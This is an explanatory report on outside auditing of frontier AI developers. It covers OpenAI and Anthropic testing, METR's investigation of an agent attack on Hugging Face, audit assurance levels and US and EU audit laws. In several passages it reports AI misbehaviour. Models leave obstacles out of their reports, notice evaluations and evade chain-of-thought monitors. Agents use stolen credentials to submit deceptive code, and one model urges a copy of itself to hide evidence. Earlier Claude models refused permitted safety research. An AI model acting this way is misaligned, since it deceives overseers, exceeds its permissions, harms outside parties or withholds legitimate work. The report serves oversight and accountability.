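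It is also hard to tell what standard OpenAI applied. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

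Leaving out a known obstacle is a mild kind of deception, and deception was one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. To check, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the standard that OpenAI applied to them.

### Changed commitments and shorter tests

Safety frameworks are supposed to limit this discretion by settling in advance what a company will do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The same revision introduced the regular risk reports Anthropic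 now publishes.

The argument may be right, and it resembles the one for OpenAI's clause about rivals. But Anthropic both decided on the change and benefits commercially from it. If a company can withdraw a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, outsiders can learn from it what the company currently intends, but not much about what the company will do under pressure.

Most reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days for work that had once taken months.

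OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly through automation, and its framework from that month describes automated tests designed to keep up with more frequent releases. Automation saves time where a machine can grade the answers, but it helps less with slow, exploratory testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI has slowed down since the Hugging Face attack. eWeek reported that it was keeping its most advanced training paused while it established alignment benchmarks, and that customers should expect longer waits between releases.

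### The dismissal of three researchers

Staff who disagree with a verdict can also act as a check on it if they feel able to speak up. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

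OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it has not made the details public. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). That wording leaves open whether contact with METR was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

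The researchers describe it differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says she was given an unrelated reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had received that access for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

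Outsiders can't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. Korbak could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing the job OpenAI had given him, especially since, according to the letter, the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI also needs some confidentiality rules, because a company that can't control what its staff pass on will show auditors less.

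Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious. If they think that talking to METR is dangerous, OpenAI's leaders will hear fewer objections and outsiders will learn less. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors less access. Its November agreements with four outside assessors suggest that it has not given up on outside assessment altogether.

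### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a company checking its own product. Two of the airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on its behalf while the company pays them. Its reasons are much like those for letting AI developers judge their own models. Company engineers know the design best, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had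 delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. It eventually delegated approval of the plane's MCAS flight-control software too.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change. The inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not, because Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing it. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

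Another warning, from a Boeing simulator test, did not reach the FAA. In 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result catastrophic, while Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of the simulator result and had not passed it on. The committee concluded that having Boeing employees act for the FAA created inherent conflicts of interest. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents in this role reported potential undue pressure.

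Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training, so anyone who treated MCAS as a major change threatened a selling point. Some of what followed may have been deceit. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. But an international panel of aviation authorities described a more ordinary failure, in which the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments that went to separate groups, so its full significance was hard to recognise.

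The case is evidence against relying on liability. The MAX was grounded for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of such losses had not made the company share what its staff knew. The case is also evidence against assuming that an outside judge will do better. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

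The comparison with AI is imperfect. Boeing's employees applied the FAA's rules, so investigators could check their work against them, whereas AI developers mostly write their own rules. Boeing's engineers also understood how MCAS worked, and an expert with the right documents could have seen that it relied on one sensor. An auditor of an AI model could receive every document and still miss a fault, because the developer may not have found it either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It concedes that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

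AI developers have one advantage over Boeing because they can restrict a model on their own servers within hours. But they share Boeing's problem that people inside the company can know about a danger without the decision-makers learning of it, as happened with OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June.

### What an outsider could verify

A pass means little unless the developer chose demanding tests, set its standard before seeing the scores, and examined passes as sceptically as failures. Someone must also have had the power to stop the launch, and the developer must have published the evidence against the model. An outsider with access to internal records could check much of this.

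| Judgement | What an outsider could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Which tests the developer planned, ran and dropped | Whether there is a danger that nobody thought to test for |
| Setting thresholds | Whether a threshold changed before or after the scores came in | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| Reading results | Transcripts, and how often staff excused a failure or questioned a pass | Whether a borderline verdict was right |
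| Deciding on release | Who recommended what, and whether leaders overruled them | Why the leaders decided as they did |
| Publishing | Whether the system card matches the internal record | Whether the internal record is complete |

Without that access, outsiders can do little more than compare published versions of a framework and ask why they differ. Even with access, outsiders may have their own reasons to be lenient with a company that pays them or grants them access.

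Developers could make their testing easier to check by giving an outsider their planned tests and thresholds before testing begins, then explaining every departure from the plan. Drug companies register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. The outsider would only have to notice when a test was dropped or a threshold changed, which does not require knowing the model better than its developer does. Registration would also cover models that never reach the market. Without it, the public first learned from a newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

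## What outside auditors can check, and what they have found

Outside auditors who want to check a developer's judgement need access to its models and records, independence from the company, and enough expertise to understand what they find. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much access and independence to allow.

### What an auditor needs

Auditors with the least access see only a model's output. Brundage and colleagues set the minimum as being able to send the model prompts through its programming interface, without tight limits on the number. The chain of thought shows some of the reasons for an action. Auditors who can also see the weights and internal activity, or train the model further, can look for things that do not appear in its output or chain of thought. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the investigators exposed one of the two sandbagging models only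 once they could train it.

Auditors also need access to models that customers never get. Testing a version without safeguards shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, and a company's riskiest model may be one it uses only internally.

Access to the company is a separate matter, for which Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to see how the company uses its computing power, which helps to show whether it has disclosed everything. For example, if many of its chips had spent a month on work that nobody had mentioned, the auditor could ask about that work.

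They want this wider view because an audit can be right about what it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. The examined model may be the best behaved of the company's models, and its settings may change after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. The company may also protect its product well but store its model weights carelessly.

Companies worry that auditors will leak what they see. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team reads confidential files in an isolated room or on monitored computers. The auditor needs protection too, because a developer that could watch the auditor's tests could train its next model to pass them. A system designed to keep each side's secrets from the other has been tested with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models not used commercially.

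An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope and who approves publication. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and industry to observe a waiting period. They also want standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

Few organisations have experts in all three of AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, so the paper suggests that a lead auditor hire specialists. Several of its authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research. These authors know the work well, but they also stand to gain if demand for it grows.

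### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's results.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to reveal; anything the company hides |
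| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's capability tests give the results it reported, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that extends to the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
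| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that the designers had never thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-4 the auditor no longer assumes this. Brundage and colleagues think that level may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

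They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and thought AAL-2 could be by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

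None of the example conclusions is that a model is safe. An AAL-2 auditor who reproduces a company's tests can confirm that the company reported its scores honestly. But if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, it will probably do so again for the auditor. Higher levels reduce doubts about the company's honesty much more quickly than doubts about the tests. Even at AAL-3, the paper lists unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties.

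### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from outside AI. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Audit teams need scientific qualifications and must renew their certification every two years, and a firm can audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all of them.

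Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
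- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Near the end, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of plants under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often with a figure just below it. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80%. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most.

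Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully for the plants researchers assigned to them than for the clients who paid them directly, so the improvement did not come from hiring auditors who were more honest.

The repeat visits can strongly deter falsification even though they cover only a fifth of the readings. If the agency picks readings independently, the chance that it rechecks none of an auditor's ten falsified readings is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

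Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. In pollution audits, a second inspector can measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar figure. A second AI auditor can rerun a capability test or reread a sample of transcripts, but can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. Repeat checks would therefore keep AI auditors honest about what they observed, but do less to keep their overall risk judgements honest.

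METR, the best-known assessor of AI companies, depends on them more for access than for money. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. But each company can refuse it access next time. Random assignment is the most relevant part of the Gujarat experiment for such an assessor, because it prevents a company from punishing a harsh auditor by choosing another.

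### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can achieve with deep access to a narrow subject. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits in July and August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

The period that OpenAI set for the investigation began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, which explains why news reports gave different start dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had recently proposed for any such investigation. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misconduct, and the answer was yes.

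The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent a recurrence. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would want to know about most of these.

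The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written, but could not rerun an episode with different instructions to see what changed. Anthropic and AISI did this with their own episodes.

Wijk and colleagues first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is useful for reconstructing the attack but is little help in estimating how many agents on the message board stayed out of it, because those agents were less likely to be selected. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of them duplicates of the first set. To check that this set was nearly complete without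 relying on OpenAI's word, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to finish. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

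These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but not all of it was reliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

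OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The outside auditors' clearest addition to the public record is the finding that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They also showed that the agents had become organised, with one acting as a coordinator that, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

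Beyond that, their contribution is hard to separate from OpenAI's, because OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report. They did not see that report before publication or check its claims. If the same statement appears in both documents, readers cannot assume that two parties established it independently.

### Who controls what METR publishes

For METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report, the four companies had no right to approve what METR published, a change from some of its earlier agreements. A month later, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public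 information.

METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might covertly undermine work it had been given. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Sixteen days later, METR published a review of another section of that report, on different terms.

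| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Four companies' best internal models, with chains of thought, and non-public information on their use | No veto; companies could redact, or withdraw silently |
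| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Two versions of the model, its chain of thought and a questionnaire | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Automated-research review, November | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

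The October terms predate Anthropic's new arrangements for independent evaluators, which the company announced after Jurkovic and colleagues had begun. They expected later work to be on different terms, and the November review suggests that this is happening.

The companies seem to have used these powers sparingly. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and in March it led METR to reword one minor point about how Anthropic had trained the model. Even a rarely used veto can mislead readers, because they see only the published reviews. If 20 of every 100 reviews were unfavourable and companies blocked half of those, 89% of the published reviews would be favourable, compared with 80% of all reviews.

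One remedy is to let the reviewer announce each review before anyone knows the outcome. In March, Anthropic let METR say throughout its review of the Opus 4.6 report that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if a veto had blocked publication. For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, no company could stop publication, but each could leave without anyone being told, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered these terms to persuade companies to try something new. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether another company took part and then left.

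### What the reviews found

In most of these reviews, METR agreed with the company's conclusion but objected to the argument for it. The first such review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer who sees both can judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. METR did this again for Opus 4.6 and found all five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

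METR had more serious doubts about Anthropic's argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" because the model might recognise artificial tests and because it knew of misconduct the tests had missed. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to work by itself was a small survey of employees. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was very low, but said it was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

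Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. During the exchange, METR also learned of problems that were not in Anthropic's report. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without being noticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. METR also learned that an automated check for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but it was largely reassured because Anthropic had looked at some of those tasks by hand.

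In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support the conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone, but that it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

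METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR no longer objected to how the evidence was presented, but it repeated its criticism about research speeding up before full automation. An outside reader can catch a miscounted answer within days, but fixing a weak survey takes new research, so criticism of a survey may affect only the next report.

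METR's agreement in March and in May relied partly on events after Opus 4.6 was released, so neither review could have justified releasing it. The reviews could still improve later decisions, and METR's criticism about gradual speed-up foreshadowed its disagreement with Anthropic in November over whether a warning threshold had been crossed.

Outsiders get firmer results when they attack a company's defences. David Rein spent three weeks playing the part of a hostile model inside Anthropic. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, METR has since run a similar exercise at OpenAI with help from a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new weaknesses. When an attack succeeds, nobody needs to argue about how many tests are enough, and the company has something specific to repair.

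A company can sometimes find problems just by preparing records for an outside auditor. Anthropic says it discovered its fourth containment incident because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Putting together a complete set revealed that its earlier search had missed some.

Outside testers can contribute a good deal simply by running different tests from the developer's. Claude models before Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. In a passage that METR quotes, Anthropic writes that this had not been much of an obstacle to its own research but was especially common in AISI's tests. AISI met the problem more often because it was asking the models to do different things. Before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, AISI also recorded the simulated attacks on outsiders described earlier, in exercises it had built after its own incident.

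### Auditors' own weaknesses

Auditors can have security failures too, and METR (2026) disclosed two of its own. In March, attackers stole a digital key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR did not notice sooner because its own tests already used so much computing that the extra activity did not stand out, and because the credits were free, so it received no bill. In May, another group of attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a route to unpublished test data, including data from sensitive models that had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

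Outside testers were also involved in many of the year's containment failures, including AISI's and those in the environments that Irregular supplied for Anthropic and Meta. The software developer Willison (2026) reports on his blog that Irregular also ran a test in May in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, and that the firm was involved in incidents at OpenAI. When several developers use the same outside firm, one faulty set-up can cause failures at all of them.

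Each additional auditor adds a place from which secrets can leak or a model can escape. If each of ten auditors had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, because less material has to leave the building. METR keeps its most sensitive information behind internal barriers, and the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to it. METR has since hired a head of security. An initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that agents had broken into anyone else's systems.

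The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews, model evaluations and red-team exercises at named companies between March and early November, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. The public therefore knows most about the company that has opened up most, which can make that company look worse than a rival nobody has examined. Relying on one organisation also repeats its blind spots in every review. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-4, several separately chosen teams check the same company.

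METR is open about how much it depends on companies' goodwill. In the Frontier Risk Report, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware during their investigation that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators after an incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. In both cases, the investigators stand by their conclusions.

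METR's concessions all lead it to say less that the company would find unwelcome, and readers can't correct for omissions they haven't seen. In fairness, METR tells readers what it conceded, and nobody would otherwise have had the access. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to make such concessions.

Independent auditors would still face the technical problems. A model that recognises a developer's tests may also recognise an auditor's. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated, cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly. In one incident that OpenAI reported, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such conduct, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR added that it might become more worried if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might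 only have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ordinary tests before release could not determine whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

Auditors usually run fewer tests than developers, so they are even less likely to find rare failures by testing. They can, however, find out how much of its own activity a company monitors. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic's monitoring covered about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in the setting under review. If that 10% were a random sample, monitoring would have a 90% chance of missing a single serious incident and about a one in three chance of missing all of ten separate incidents. METR recommended raising the coverage to nearly 100%.

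## What the law requires, and the dispute over compulsory audits

METR could study these companies only because they allowed it to. As of December 2026, no American law requires the developer of a leading AI model to admit a safety auditor. Illinois will require this from 2028, and developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice have promised to use outside evaluators in most cases.

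### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must try to make these models misbehave as part of the testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

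The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process, judged partly by benchmark scores. They can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

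The first exception makes sense for minor updates. But a successor that more often recognises when it is being tested can look safer than its predecessor without being safer, and that result could then exempt it from an outside check.

The Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it largely doesn't cover models used only inside the company. It probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research prototype, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face. For covered models, the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

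### California, New York and Illinois

California was nearly the first to make audits compulsory. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026 and does not require audits.

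*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

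New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its legislators had wanted it to require audits, but according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that requirement was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes the law for leaving outside involvement almost entirely to the developer.

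All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. They also require transparency reports and require developers to report catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents to state officials (DLA Piper, 2026). None of the states prescribes particular tests, and a company can still write a weak framework or weaken a strong one. In Illinois, a company that makes a material change must publish a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

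Illinois added a compulsory audit through the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same redacted copy to the state.

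The auditor's main task is to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for frameworks, which include following its own framework. An auditor could find that a company ran every test it promised and applied every threshold correctly, without having to say whether the thresholds were sensible.

The law also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced in Gujarat. The Illinois General Assembly did forbid developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But every auditor will know that a developer that dislikes them can hire a different auditor the next year.

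| Regime | Outside check | Internal use | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Evaluation of each systemic risk for signatories, with two exceptions | Mostly outside the Act if purely internal | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | None required | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
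| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None required | Risk assessments to the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US and UK testing agreements | Government testing, by consent | Only if the company agrees | No legal duty | None |

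The American fines are small. For the smallest company that Illinois covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost about the same amount, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for completing it. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine would.

### Testing by agreement

The government institutes in the last row of the table have technical expertise but little legal power. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute also works by agreement. It recorded GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders before the model went on sale, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to delay the release.

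President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 extended this voluntary approach with a framework under which the government can get up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance.

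CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what a model had to do to pass, or whether the tests were pass-or-fail at all.

### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), fines could reach $2 million a day, or ten times that for a company that ignored an emergency order.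 The bill was still in committee in late November.

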